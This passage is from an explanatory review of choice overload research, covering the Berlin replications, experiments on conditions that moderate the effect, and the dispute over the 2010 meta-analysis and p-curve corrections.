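The original experiments were American and the Berlin repetitions German, so nationality might explain why their results differed. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2009) tested this in *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?* with closely matched experiments in both countries. When people chose classical music from six or 30 options, the effect size was −0.17 in Germany and −0.05 in the United States, so neither group showed overload. Reutskaja and Hogarth, however, found overload in three European countries. Nationality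 therefore does not seem to be the explanation, at least at this broad level.

The choice of jams for the smaller display is a more plausible explanation. When Scheibehenne had students rate his jams by name, as Iyengar and Lepper had done, the two rated least attractive were among those that shoppers tasted and bought most often. If Iyengar and Lepper's ratings were just as unreliable, the six jams in their smaller display could have been the best of the range by chance.

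He tested this idea with restaurants. Eighty students saw descriptions of either 30 Berlin restaurants or only the most popular restaurant from each of five cuisines. They then said which prize they would take if they won a lottery, 30 euros in cash or a 40-euro voucher for a restaurant on their list. Of those who saw the five favourites, 30% chose the voucher, compared with 35% of those who saw all 30, so even a small set of favourites had no advantage. Lucky selection also cannot explain the Godiva result, because the researchers in that study rotated the small sets.

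Familiarity might also protect people from overload, as having an ideal chocolate in mind did in Chernev's experiments. But most participants in the jelly-bean experiment had never eaten a jelly bean, and their results did not differ from those of the others. Scheibehenne and colleagues also gave people a one-euro coin that they could keep or donate to a charity on a list. When the charities were well known, 25 of 30 people donated with two names on the list and 28 of 30 with 30 names. When the charities were obscure, 19 of 29 donated with five names and 20 of 28 with 40. Overload may occur only when the options are unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity alone did not produce it in these experiments.

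Small differences in procedure are harder to rule out as an explanation. Iyengar told Scheibehenne that the jars in California had been somewhat disordered, whereas his stood in neat rows. A messy table might make 24 jams look like more, or make it harder to see what is on offer. Thirty jelly bean flavours may also have felt less excessive than 30 Godiva chocolates. People offered 30 jelly bean flavours rated the selection as only slightly larger than ideal, while people offered 30 Godivas rated theirs as somewhat further above ideal, relative to the spread of ratings in each experiment. But Scheibehenne doubts that disorder could explain the complete absence of an effect in Berlin, and the jelly bean participants still found it harder to choose from 30 flavours than from six.

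The remaining explanation is chance. Scheibehenne compared Iyengar and Lepper's jam and chocolate results with his own three and found that they differed far more than random variation between participants would produce (his test statistic was 38, against a threshold of 9.5). For the jams, however, this test overstates the disagreement. It uses the effect size among people who stopped, 0.77, rather than the figure for all passers-by, which is about 0.4, with a range of 0.2 to 0.6. It also treats every shopper as an independent observation, although the researchers assigned displays to hours, not individuals. Shoppers who arrive in the same hour share conditions such as the crowd at the table and the assistant who greets them. With so few hours in two Saturdays, a couple of unusual ones could have produced much of the remaining gap.

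The chocolate experiment is harder to explain that way because the researchers assigned individuals. Its sample was small, but an effect of 0.88 is too large for ordinary sampling error alone to explain. Neither the work with jelly beans nor Greifeneder's work with chocolates came close to reproducing it.

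## Experiments that change the conditions of choice

If 24 jams put shoppers off in California but not in Berlin, something besides the number of jams may determine whether overload occurs. Chernev and colleagues pooled earlier experiments and sorted the possible factors into four groups. The review *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) uses the same four groups.

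Preference uncertainty means the chooser has no settled idea of what they want. The complexity of the set depends on how the options compare, for example whether one is clearly best. The difficulty of the task depends on the circumstances of the choice, such as time limits, layout and having to explain the decision. The chooser's goal may be to browse rather than buy, or to pick a shop rather than a product.

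To show that one of these conditions matters, a researcher usually needs four groups, with few or many options and with or without the condition. The effect of adding options has to differ between the groups with the condition and the groups without it. Finding overload in only one of these halves isn't enough, because that can easily happen by chance. With the same total number of people, the difference between the two effects has twice the standard error (the typical size of sampling error) of a simple comparison between few options and many, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many participants. Most of these experiments had fewer than 200 participants.

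### Preference uncertainty

In Chernev's 2003 chocolate experiments, the larger set helped people who had an ideal chocolate in mind and harmed people who did not. This is likely because someone who wants dark chocolate with hazelnuts knows what to look for, and a larger set is more likely to contain it.

If knowing what one wants protects against overload, expertise should too. Mogilner, Rudnick and Iyengar reported in 2008 that large sets harmed people with little knowledge of the product but not experienced choosers. Scheibehenne and colleagues could not confirm this in a music experiment with 80 students in Berlin and 87 in Indiana. Each student chose one CD from a set of six and another from a set of 30, so the researchers could give each an overload score based on satisfaction, regret and the price they would pay for the CD. Knowledge of classical music explained only about 1% of the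 variation in these scores.

The scores are also weak evidence that some people are prone to overload and others immune. Forty-six people did better with the small set on all three measures, and 58 did better with the large set on all three. Because the measures were closely related, chance alone could have produced two groups of roughly this size.

Brand names might help people who have no settled preference. In experiments by Misuraca and colleagues, people chose from six or 24 mobile phones. Overload occurred when the phones had no brand names, but not when they carried names such as Apple or Samsung. The team later found the same pattern among adolescents. Buyers may use a brand name both to judge quality and to recall what they like, and the result does not show which of these matters. Well-known names made no such difference in the Berlin charity experiments.

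Liat Hadar and Sanjay Sood found nearly the opposite for people who merely feel knowledgeable. *When Knowledge Is Demotivating* (2014) reports three studies in which they manipulated how much people thought they knew. The Association for Psychological Science's *Knowledgeable Consumers Are More Likely to Buy When Given Fewer Options* describes the first study. Some participants heard that the others included coffee experts, which made them feel ignorant, while some heard that they were being compared with teenagers, which made them feel well informed. Everyone then picked a product from either five or 25 options and said whether, if they won a prize, they would rather have the product or five dollars.

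People who felt well informed were less likely to take the product when they had 25 options, while people who felt ignorant were more likely to. Hadar and Sood think a wide range gives people who feel ignorant useful information about the product. A study with wine supports this explanation. People who felt ignorant preferred more bottles when the labels described the flavour or the grape, but not when they gave less helpful details such as the name of the winery.

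These results do not directly contradict Chernev's, because stating an ideal gives a chooser something to search for, but feeling like an expert does not. A coffee drinker who compares himself with teenagers learns nothing about coffee or which one he would like. He may expect more of himself, and find 25 coffees harder to judge than he thought an informed person should.

The practical advice from this work goes further than the experiments. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, recommends offering more options where people often feel ignorant, such as in health insurance and retirement plans. But Hadar told the Association for Psychological Science that employees feel ignorant about retirement plans because the information is too complex, and that they become reluctant to join as options are added. By the logic of the wine study, an employer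 would have to make the descriptions easier to understand before adding options. The studies also measured willingness to buy, so they don't show whether a longer list would lead anyone to a better plan.

### Complexity of the set

According to Misuraca and colleagues, Dhar found in 1997 that people put off choosing more often as the number of attractive options grew, and less often as the number of unattractive ones grew. Search models predict the reverse, because in them people give up when poor options waste their time. Dhar's result better fits the explanation that people hesitate because choosing one option means losing another they want.

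Such trade-offs are easier when the options differ in the same respects, as with three laptops that have 8, 16 and 32 gigabytes of memory. If instead one has a touch screen, another a better camera and the third a longer battery life, the buyer has to give up two of these features to get one. Gourville and Soman studied this distinction in *Overchoice and Assortment Type* (2005), which Misuraca and colleagues cite as evidence that people are more likely to put off a choice when each option has features the others lack.

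Experiments can also vary the number of attributes on which options differ. Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber (2010), in *Less may be more when choosing is difficult*, asked 121 students in Mannheim to choose a coloured pen from a printed chart of six, 15 or 30. For half the students, the pens differed only in colour. For the rest, they also differed in design, width, ink colour, how long the ink lasted and how well it resisted light. The students, about 20 in each of the six groups, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 9.

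| | Six pens | 15 pens | 30 pens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens differed in colour only | 6.88 | 7.55 | 7.07 |
| Pens differed in six attributes | 7.68 | 7.00 | 6.53 |

Students who chose from 30 pens were less satisfied than students who chose from six when the pens differed in six attributes (effect size about 0.81), but not when they differed only in colour (about −0.12). The researchers had drawn the smaller sets at random from the larger one, so careful selection cannot explain why students with six pens were more satisfied.

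The two effects differ by 1.34 points on the nine-point scale, but because each group had so few students, the 95% range runs from about 0.1 to 2.6 points. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the number of attributes matters, but almost no evidence of how much it matters.

Greifeneder and colleagues attribute the harm to complexity, and students did rate the choice among 30 detailed pens as the most complex. But complexity alone does not predict the results. Students choosing among six pens that differed only in colour rated their choice the simplest, yet were less satisfied than those choosing among six detailed pens. The extra information seems to have helped students with six pens and hurt those with 30. Greifeneder and colleagues suggest that complexity lowers satisfaction only above some threshold, an idea they call speculative.

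They repeated the experiment with 105 students and a more valuable product, MP3 players, which the students had a chance of winning. The players differed in either four or nine attributes. The researchers avoided using players that differed in only one attribute this time because people can make that choice with a simple rule, such as picking their favourite colour. With nine attributes, students were less satisfied after choosing from 30 players than from six, by roughly half a standard deviation. With four attributes, there was no reliable difference. These results support the original finding, though they come from the same team.

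The number of attributes can't explain why the Californian shoppers bought so little, since the jams differed only in flavour. Greifeneder and colleagues suspect that something like the arrangement of the jars was responsible. Reviewers also disagree with them about how to classify the number of attributes. Misuraca and colleagues treat it as part of the difficulty of the task, because it concerns how much information people have to process rather than how good the options are.

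### Difficulty of the task

People with plenty of time can adjust their search to the size of the set. In the music experiment, the Berlin students took an average of 29 seconds to choose from six CDs and 64 seconds to choose from 30. They looked up details of five CDs in the small set and 16 in the large one, and spent about five seconds on each. At that speed, a student with only 30 seconds could look at about six CDs from either set.

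If the CDs in both sets are equally good on average, that student should end up with an equally good one from either. She may feel worse about a choice from the larger set, because she knows she has not looked at the other 24 CDs. Misuraca and colleagues cite Inbar and colleagues (2011) for the claim that people under time pressure are more likely to defer, choose at random and regret their choice later. Random choice would lower decision quality. Haynes found in 2009 that people choosing among lottery prizes were less satisfied when there were more prizes.

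Having to explain a choice also makes choosing harder, and it was the only condition that produced overload in the experiments of Scheibehenne and colleagues. They gave 119 people in Berlin a list of small charities and asked whether they would donate one euro of their earnings. Donors had to write down why they had chosen that charity over the others. When the list had five charities, 37 of 42 people donated (88%), compared with 28 of 39 (72%) when it had 40 and 28 of 38 (74%) when it had 80.

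Explaining a choice seems to be harder with a longer list. Donors wrote an average of 74 characters when they chose from five charities and 100 when they chose from 40. In a similar experiment in the United States, donors did not have to explain their choice, and the share of people who gave did not fall as the list grew. Of those offered five charities, 29 of 36 gave, compared with 32 of 37 offered 40 and 34 of 39 offered 79.

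However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The differences in Berlin are significant by the usual standard only in a one-sided test, which ignores differences opposite to the prediction. Scheibehenne and colleagues also warn that they compared separate experiments rather than randomly assigning people to explain or not. In their earlier Berlin experiment without explanations, 66% donated with five small charities and 71% with 40. People with 40 charities therefore donated about equally often in both experiments. The contrast comes from people with five charities, who gave much more often when they had to explain themselves, which is hard to account for if explaining is a burden.

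The change between the two experiments is 22 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15, so it could be due to chance. The idea has some independent support, as Misuraca and colleagues report that Gourville and Soman also linked accountability to deferral when sets are large.

According to Misuraca and colleagues, the 2008 work by Mogilner and colleagues found that sorting a large set of options into categories reduced overload, and that labels such as A and B worked as well as labels that described the products. Shoppers cannot learn from a letter which product they will like, so these labels apparently made people more satisfied without improving what they chose.

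Tannenbaum and Goldstein found, however, that the way organisers group the items on a menu changes which option people pick. Their examples of menus include retirement funds and the lists from which doctors order treatments. Someone who groups options to make a choice easier may therefore also influence what people choose.

Levav and colleagues found in 2010 that people who went through several sets of options were more satisfied when the smaller sets came first. Greifeneder and colleagues cite work suggesting that choosing is less complex when options come one at a time, while Misuraca and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which people were more satisfied when they saw all the options at once. Both can be true, because a person who sees one option at a time has less to compare but may keep imagining a better one still to come.

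### The chooser's goal

Misuraca and colleagues conclude that people who are only browsing are less likely than buyers to be overwhelmed by a large set of options, because browsers do not have to give anything up. The same reasoning applies to someone who is choosing a shop and has not yet thought about choosing a product there.

In *Decision Focus and Consumer Choice among Assortments*, Chernev (2006) tested this with four experiments in which students chose between a smaller and a larger menu. He led some to think about the menu and others to think about the item they would later have to pick from it.

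| Menus | Thinking about the menu | Chose the smaller | Thinking about the item | Chose the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 36 snacks | Would explain choice of vending machine | 1 of 57 | Would explain choice of snacks | 19 of 54 |
| 24 or 88 chocolates | Had just rated a set of 80 | 1 of 46 | Had just chosen from a set of 80 | 15 of 92 |
| 12 or 60 pens | Would buy a pen next month | 1 of 36 | Would buy a pen at once | 10 of 52 |
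| 6 or 24 hotels | Would explain choice of travel agency | 1 of 41 | Would explain choice of hotel | 15 of 44 |

(Chernev printed the sizes of the two pen groups the other way round, but only this order fits his percentages.)

In each experiment, one person who was thinking about the menu chose the smaller menu, compared with between 16% and 35% of those thinking about the item. The chocolate experiment comes closest to comparing browsers with buyers. All its participants had looked at the same 80 Godiva chocolates, but only some had needed to pick one. Among those who had to pick, about 28% of the people who found it difficult then preferred the shop with fewer chocolates, compared with 7.5% of those who found it easy.

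People can prefer a short menu because its options are well chosen, as well as because it makes choosing easier. The smaller vending machine held the most popular snack of each kind. When Chernev asked the students who were thinking about snacks for their reasons, 21% mentioned an easier decision and 11% mentioned the popular selection, but more than half mentioned variety.

The hotel experiment avoided this problem by including the six hotels in the larger set and giving every hotel the same amenities. But with identical amenities, people had little reason to want 24 hotels and no obvious way to explain choosing one over another. When Chernev put one hotel on the beachfront to make it stand out, only one of 26 students who expected to explain their choice of hotel preferred the smaller set. When one hotel was a Ritz-Carlton and the rest had unfamiliar names, none of 23 did. The smaller set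 seems to lose most of its appeal when one option is easy to defend.

Even among students thinking about the item, most chose the larger menu in all four experiments. Chernev measured which menu people wanted, which does not show whether they would have been happier with the smaller one or chosen better from it.

Adding just one option can also make a menu less appealing. *Consumers Undervalue Multi-Option Alternatives in Two-Stage Choice* (Smith, 2023) describes ten experiments with consumer goods and gambles in which people first chose between alternatives, some of which led to a further choice. People were less likely to choose an otherwise attractive alternative when it also included a less valuable option, and the size of the drop depended on the gap in value between the better option and the worse one. For example, people might be less likely to choose a café voucher if it offered a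 choice between an excellent coffee and a mediocre one than if it offered only the excellent coffee. On the standard view, the extra option should not make the voucher worth less.

Two coffees are too few to overwhelm anyone, so people may instead judge a menu by something like the average quality of its contents. This would also help explain why Chernev's students usually wanted the larger menu, since its extra chocolates and pens were not obviously worse than the others. People may also prefer a shorter menu to avoid regret, as in Sarver's restaurant example. Loewenfeld (2026), in *Menu Preferences*, registered an experiment in July 2026 to examine whether a preference for smaller menus comes from regret or from simple rules for judging menus.

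The appeal of a large selection can outweigh the difficulty of choosing from it. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson told Stanford Magazine that in his research more options made people more likely to buy, especially when they were deciding whether to buy that kind of product at all. He said a chocolate shop with a wide range draws people in, and once inside they are likely to find something they like. He added that the benefit would not always outweigh the harm, and it did not do so at the Californian jam table.

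The effect of the number of options also depends on whom the choice is for. Misuraca and colleagues report that Polman found in 2012 that people choosing wines, ice cream or school courses for themselves were more satisfied after choosing from a small set, while people choosing for somebody else were more satisfied after choosing from a large one.

Schwartz's distinction between maximizers and satisficers is also about goals. Haynes and Olson found in 2007 that when a set grew from three options to ten, maximizers reported a larger increase in difficulty and frustration than satisficers. A 2006 survey of students by Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz found that maximizers got jobs that paid 20% more than satisficers' jobs, but were less satisfied with the jobs they got. The higher salaries suggest better decisions by at least one standard, though the survey did not vary how many jobs the students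 could choose from.

In the music experiment, maximizers were no more prone to overload than anyone else. The correlation between maximizing and the overload score was close to zero in Indiana and only slightly larger in Berlin. A weak link may have gone undetected because the questionnaire's items were not closely correlated with one another. *When Plentiful Platforms Pay Off* (Mathmann, Chylinski and colleagues, 2017) found that people in a frame of mind to compare options carefully valued a product more highly when it came from a larger set. Some of these people may enjoy having more to compare, although Schwartz would expect them to suffer most from a long list.

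## The dispute over the average effect

Most of the conditions that might cause overload have been tested in only one or two experiments. An alternative is to average the results of all the experiments. Scheibehenne and colleagues did this in 2010 and found that adding options made almost no difference on average. Chernev and two co-authors objected that a single average was the wrong thing to look for. In 2014, a third team used a new method to estimate how much of the published harm would remain after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

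### How the experiments are pooled

The simplest way to pool experiments is to average their effect sizes, giving more weight to larger experiments because chance affects them less. This treats every experiment as a measurement of the same quantity. But adding jams may not have the same effect as adding dating partners, so Scheibehenne and colleagues used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between experiments:

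dᵢ = D + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here dᵢ is the effect size found in experiment i, D is the average true effect, uᵢ is the gap between D and the true effect in that experiment, and eᵢ is sampling error. The gaps have variance τ², and sampling error has variance sᵢ², which shrinks as the number of participants grows.

The researcher first estimates τ² from how much more the results differ than sampling error would make them differ. D is then a weighted average:

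D = Σwᵢdᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

For example, sᵢ² is about 0.008 for the Berlin jam experiment, with 504 people, and 0.32 for a jelly-bean experiment with 18. Based on sampling error alone, the jam experiment would get 40 times as much weight. Adding the estimated τ² of 0.12 to both figures reduces the ratio to about 3.4. A large experiment gives a precise estimate of the effect, but only in its own setting.

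### An average of zero and a wide spread

Scheibehenne and colleagues searched journals and conference proceedings, contacted other researchers and posted calls on internet newsgroups for unpublished work. Their 63 comparisons came from 13 journal articles and 16 unpublished manuscripts, and covered 5,036 people.

The average effect was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Even at 0.12, the harm from a larger set would be small, since about 55% of people with the smaller set would be more satisfied than the average person with the larger one.

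Two features of the collection that could have pulled the average towards zero have little effect on it. Scheibehenne and colleagues entered an effect of zero for seven comparisons without exact figures, but the average is still about 0.02 without those seven. Their list also lacks Iyengar and Lepper's essay experiment, and including it would raise the average by less than 0.01.

A University of Chicago press release about the work, *Too many choices?* (2010), had "more is usually better" in its title. An average effect of zero does not show that more options are usually better or usually worse.

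The average is also a poor guide to any one experiment, because the results differed far more than chance would explain. From sampling error alone, a measure of spread called Q would have been about 62. It was 192, so real differences between experiments account for about 68% of the variation, or (192 − 62) / 192.

A τ² of 0.12 means that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.35. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −0.66 and 0.70. Adding options would then harm decisions with an effect size above 0.2 in roughly 30% of settings and improve them by at least that much in roughly 26%.

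Much of this spread comes from a few extreme results. When Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and the six lowest, the average was 0.001, so the near-zero average does not depend on them. The share of variation due to real differences fell to 22%, but this doesn't show that the extreme results were flukes, because removing extremes always makes the remaining results look more alike.

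They then used regression to test whether features that they could code for every experiment predicted its effect size. Four of them did.

| Feature of the experiment | Change in d | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome was the amount people consumed | −0.87 | 0.21 |
| People had expertise or prior preferences | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| Result appeared in a journal | +0.27 | 0.10 |
| Each later year of publication | −0.05 | 0.02 |

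The effect did not depend reliably on whether the choice was real or hypothetical, whether the outcome was satisfaction or choice, whether the experiment took place in the United States, or how many options the larger set contained. A curve that allowed overload to begin only beyond some number of options explained just 2% of the variation. With all the features in the regression, the variance between experiments (τ²) fell from 0.12 to 0.07, so much of it remained unexplained.

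The result for prior preferences fits Chernev's finding that a larger set helps people who have an ideal in mind. But it provides little independent support, because only five comparisons involved people with expertise or prior preferences, and three of those came from Chernev's own experiments.

### Publication bias

Publication bias is the tendency of journals to publish some results more readily than others. The regression suggests that journals favoured experiments that found overload, and that the earliest experiments found the most overload. It predicts an effect of 0.58 for an American journal article from 2000 about a real choice from 30 options, and −0.14 for a working paper from 2009 with the same design. However, the only results from 2000 are Iyengar and Lepper's two, so they strongly influence the trend over time.

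Without the consumption results, the average effect is about 0.16 in journals and about −0.05 in theses and other unpublished work. Someone who read only the journals could reasonably conclude that overload was real but small.

The gap may also have causes other than bias. Some experiments may have gone unpublished because they were badly run, and a badly run experiment can miss a real effect. Some of the manuscripts were also recent and may have been published later.

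Scheibehenne and colleagues noticed that the results of 0.2 or more, most of them from journals, formed a cluster slightly apart from the rest. They suggested that missing studies might eventually fill the gap, or that overload might occur in one kind of experiment and not in another. Within each cluster, the results differed no more than chance would explain, which is consistent with there being two kinds of experiment. But dividing any collection into high and low results makes each part look more uniform, and Scheibehenne and colleagues advised caution about a split they had chosen after seeing the data.

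### Opposite effects in one average

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2010) objected to the meta-analysis in the same issue of the journal, in *Commentary on Scheibehenne, Greifeneder, and Todd Choice Overload*. They argued that earlier research had already documented overload many times, so the interesting question was when it occurs. Because overload has several causes, they saw little use in searching for one effect across all conditions, or for a single condition sufficient to produce it.

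Researchers often design one half of an experiment to produce overload and the other half to produce the opposite. Averaging the two can hide both effects, as it would in Chernev's chocolate experiments.

The wide spread of true effects supports this objection, but opposing conditions within experiments do not explain why the overall average is zero. In 12 pairs of conditions, researchers varied something besides the number of options, such as time pressure or the number of attributes. Without those 24 comparisons, the remaining 39 still average about 0.02.

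Scheibehenne and colleagues had no opportunity to answer in the journal, so they responded separately in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, dated February 2011. They explained that their original analysis had left out people who had prior preferences or were under time pressure. The journal's reviewers, one of whom had co-written the objection, had asked them to add these conditions and had specifically mentioned Chernev's experiments. They also reported the average with various groups of results left out.

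| Comparisons included | Number | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 0.02 |
| No prior preferences, expertise or time pressure | 56 | 0.04 |
| The same, minus some further conditions that critics might dispute | 51 | 0.07 |
| All except the researchers' own experiments | 47 | 0.03 |
| No prior preferences, expertise, time pressure or experiments of their own | 37 | 0.14 |

The 95% interval for the last average, 0.14, still includes zero, but probably only just, since the margin of error with only 37 comparisons would be about 0.14 in either direction. This subset is therefore compatible with a small average harm. However, it leaves out the failed replications in Berlin, and nothing in the dispute gives a reason to distrust those.

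Chernev and colleagues had also written that overload reliably occurred in people without established preferences. The reply points out that this does not follow from the finding that people with clear preferences benefit from larger sets, because a lack of clear preferences may lead to overload only under certain other conditions.

The experiments also contradict the claim that a lack of preferences reliably causes overload. In 58 of the 63 comparisons, people had no strong preferences or expertise, because researchers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar products. If the claim were true, most of those comparisons should have found overload. This is strong evidence that a lack of preferences is not enough on its own, though it could still cause overload when combined with another factor, such as options that are hard to compare.

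The two sides also disagreed about what would count against the theory. Chernev and colleagues held that finding no overall effect did not contradict the choice overload hypothesis. Scheibehenne and colleagues had defined the hypothesis as the claim that adding options causes harm, and thought their result did contradict it. They accepted that someone might reasonably restrict the hypothesis to certain conditions, but wanted those conditions stated in advance. Otherwise, supporters could explain away any failure to find overload by saying the conditions had been wrong.

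They also rejected pooling only the experiments intended to demonstrate overload. Readers usually can't know what a researcher intended beforehand, and such a rule would make it easy to count the successes and dismiss the failures. Several researchers had set out to find overload and failed.

### Estimating the effect from p-values

The reply and the objection both relied on the experimental results as reported. In *p-Curve and Effect Size*, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014) tried to correct those results for publication bias, using only the statistically significant ones.

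A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. In small experiments, significant results exaggerate the effect. With 20 people in each group, the two averages have to differ by at least 0.64 standard deviations for the difference to be significant. If journals published only the significant results, readers would see effects of 0.64 or more even if the true effect were zero.

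The distribution of p-values depends on the size of the true effect. If there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a fifth of the significant ones should be below 0.01, another fifth between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. If there is an effect, very small p-values become more common. With 20 people in each group, 38% of significant p-values should be below 0.01 if the true effect is 0.42, and 71% if it is 0.91. P-curve estimates the effect by finding the size that best fits the observed p-values, given the sample sizes.

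Simonsohn and colleagues tested p-curve on data from 36 laboratories that had run the same studies and reported every result. One study asked people how willing they would be to watch their favourite team on a freezing day if they had paid for the ticket or got it free. Across all but the two largest laboratories, the average effect was 0.31, but the significant results alone averaged 0.46. P-curve gave an estimate of 0.30 using only those significant results.

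They then applied p-curve to the choice overload collection. They agreed with Chernev and colleagues that averaging opposite effects was misleading, so they divided the results by direction. The larger set had done worse in 23 cases, 13 of them significant, and better in 31, seven of them significant.

| p-value | Larger set did worse | Larger set did better |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 2 | 4 |
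| 0.01 to 0.02 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.03 to 0.04 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 2 | 0 |

If adding options had no effect, each row in the middle column should contain about 2.6 results, and the actual counts look similar. The results in favour of larger sets have more very small p-values, as expected if the benefit is real.

Simonsohn and colleagues code harm as negative and benefit as positive. The next table reverses their signs, so a positive d still means the larger set did worse.

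| Method | Larger set did worse | Larger set did better |
|---|---|---|
| Average of significant results | 0.44 | −0.77 |
| Average of all results in that direction | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| P-curve estimate | 0.07 | −0.54 |

By conventional averaging, more choice was harmful in some experiments and helpful in others. After the p-curve correction, the benefit remained but the harm almost disappeared.

The margin of error around 0.07 was wide enough to include both harms and benefits large enough to matter, so Simonsohn and colleagues did not conclude that overload was a myth. Thirteen results can settle little. If each group had 20 people and the true effect were 0.42, about five of the 13 p-values should be below 0.01, but two or fewer would be about 8% of the time.

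They concluded that if the conventional averages were right, researchers could assume overload was real and look for its causes. If p-curve was right, researchers first needed to repeat the original demonstrations with enough participants to find out whether the effect was reliable.

Dividing results by direction can push the conventional averages away from zero. If adding options never had any effect and every experiment had 80 participants, chance would still put about half the results above zero and half below, and the two halves would average about 0.18 and −0.18. Much of the 0.30 and −0.25 in the table could therefore come from dividing the results this way. The overall spread of results is better evidence that both effects exist, because it is too wide for chance to explain.

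The p-curve estimate of the benefit, −0.54, has a different weakness. Judging by the effect sizes and sample sizes in the 2010 collection, three of the seven significant results favouring larger sets come from Kahn and Wansink's jelly-bean experiments, and these have three of the four smallest p-values. Those experiments measured only how much people took, so the estimate is poor evidence that larger sets make people more satisfied or more willing to choose.

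### Criticisms of p-curve

Most later criticism of p-curve concerns sets of experiments with different true effects. van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen (2016), in *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values*, give a simple example. Suppose that half of all experiments study an effect of 0 and half study an effect of 1, with huge samples. All the experiments with a real effect will be significant, but only 5% of the others will. P-curve sees only the significant ones, so it gives

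(0.05 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 1.05 = 0.952

although the true average is 0.5. The developers of p-curve replied to this kind of criticism that the method estimates the average effect in the significant studies themselves, which is what a researcher should expect on running them again. On that reading, 0.952 is correct. But a shopkeeper who wants to know whether to stock fewer jams needs the average for shops like hers, including any where an experiment would have found nothing.

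Van Aert and colleagues recommend treating a p-curve estimate as the average effect across all studies only if real differences between studies account for less than half of the variation in results. In the full choice overload collection, such differences account for 68%. Splitting the results by direction reduces the variation within each group, but van Aert and colleagues advise grouping studies on theoretical or methodological grounds. For choice overload, that might mean separating experiments with simple options from those with complex ones.

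Differences between experiments push p-curve's estimates up, so they could have exaggerated the estimated benefit of 0.54. They are less likely to explain why the estimated harm was so close to zero.

Another bias should have made the harm look larger. Simonsohn and colleagues warn against using p-curve on experiments designed to show that an effect is strong in one condition and weak in another. To publish such an experiment, researchers usually need a significant difference between the conditions, which requires an especially small p-value in the strong condition. Several of the overload results come from experiments of this kind, including the one with pens that differed in six attributes.

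P-hacking could have pushed the estimate the other way. Researchers p-hack when they try several analyses, or add participants, until a result becomes significant. They tend to stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, which produces too many p-values just under that threshold. In simulations, Simonsohn and colleagues found that this made p-curve slightly underestimate the true effect, but van Aert and colleagues found that the bias could go in either direction, depending on the type of p-hacking. If the overload researchers had p-hacked real effects, p-curve could have underestimated the harm.

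Van Aert and colleagues also show that the estimate becomes erratic when many p-values are close to 0.05. They recommend setting the estimate to zero if the significant p-values average more than 0.025. If each p-value is taken as the midpoint of its row in the table, the average for the 13 overload results is almost exactly 0.025. By this rule, too, there is little sign of an effect, but the result could have changed noticeably if one or two p-values had been different.

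*Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen, 2016) compared p-curve with a method that Larry Hedges published in 1984. Böckenholt also co-wrote the 2010 objection. In simulations that met the assumptions of both methods, p-curve did reasonably well, but Hedges's original method did better. In more realistic simulations, p-curve did poorly, while variants of Hedges's method did well. McShane and colleagues advised against relying on any single corrected estimate and suggested trying different assumptions about publication bias to see how much the estimate changes.

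P-curve also ignores every non-significant result, which makes sense when those results are missing or untrustworthy. But Scheibehenne and colleagues had made an effort to find them. Of the 54 results that Simonsohn and colleagues divided by direction, p-curve discarded 34. According to Replication Index's *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?* (2025), researchers have rarely used p-curve to estimate effect sizes, and it does worse than other corrections when credible non-significant results are available. Corrected estimates are also generally less precise than random-effects ones, as van Assen explains in *Low(er) precision of estimators of selection models*.

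The best-known recent attack on p-curve has less bearing on choice overload because it concerns p-curve's significance tests, while the estimate of 0.07 comes from a separate procedure with the same name. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, showed that stronger evidence in one study can make the combined evidence look weaker, and that a single p-value near the limit can have too much influence. Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, largely accepted that this could happen but argued that it rarely matters with realistic data.

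The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the exchange in *On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure* (Statistical Modeling, 2025) and wrote that he would trust neither the tests nor the estimates. He values p-curve mainly for comparing published p-values with those expected if researchers reported everything. That comparison still raises a fair doubt about choice overload, because the significant results showing harm look much as they would if journals had picked them from many experiments with no effect.

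### What each side had shown by 2014

Scheibehenne and colleagues showed that adding options does not generally make people less satisfied or less likely to choose. The average effect they found stayed small under every rule they tried for including experiments, and p-curve's critics gave no reason to doubt that result. They also showed that unfamiliar products and a lack of preferences do not reliably produce overload. They did not show that overload never occurs, and their own figures suggest that true effects vary widely in both directions.

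Chernev and colleagues were right that an average effect of zero can hide real harm, and they could point to individual experiments with large effects. But those experiments were mostly small, and many came from journals that seem to have favoured such results. In 2010 they offered no pooled evidence that any particular condition reliably causes overload.

Simonsohn and colleagues showed that the significant findings of harm, taken together, were too weak to settle whether overload was real. Their estimate was also too imprecise to rule it out. They called for large, direct replications of the original experiments. Chernev and colleagues had called for a meta-analysis organised around the causes of overload, and they published one in 2015.

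## The 2015 review by Chernev and colleagues, and its reanalyses

In 2015, Chernev and colleagues pooled 99 observations from 7,202 people to find out when larger sets of options do harm. They concluded that four conditions make overload more likely: a complex set of options, a difficult task, uncertain preferences and a strong wish to minimise effort. They also reported that the overall effect of adding options was significant after they accounted for these conditions. Five years earlier, Scheibehenne and colleagues had found an average effect of almost zero.

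### What they pooled

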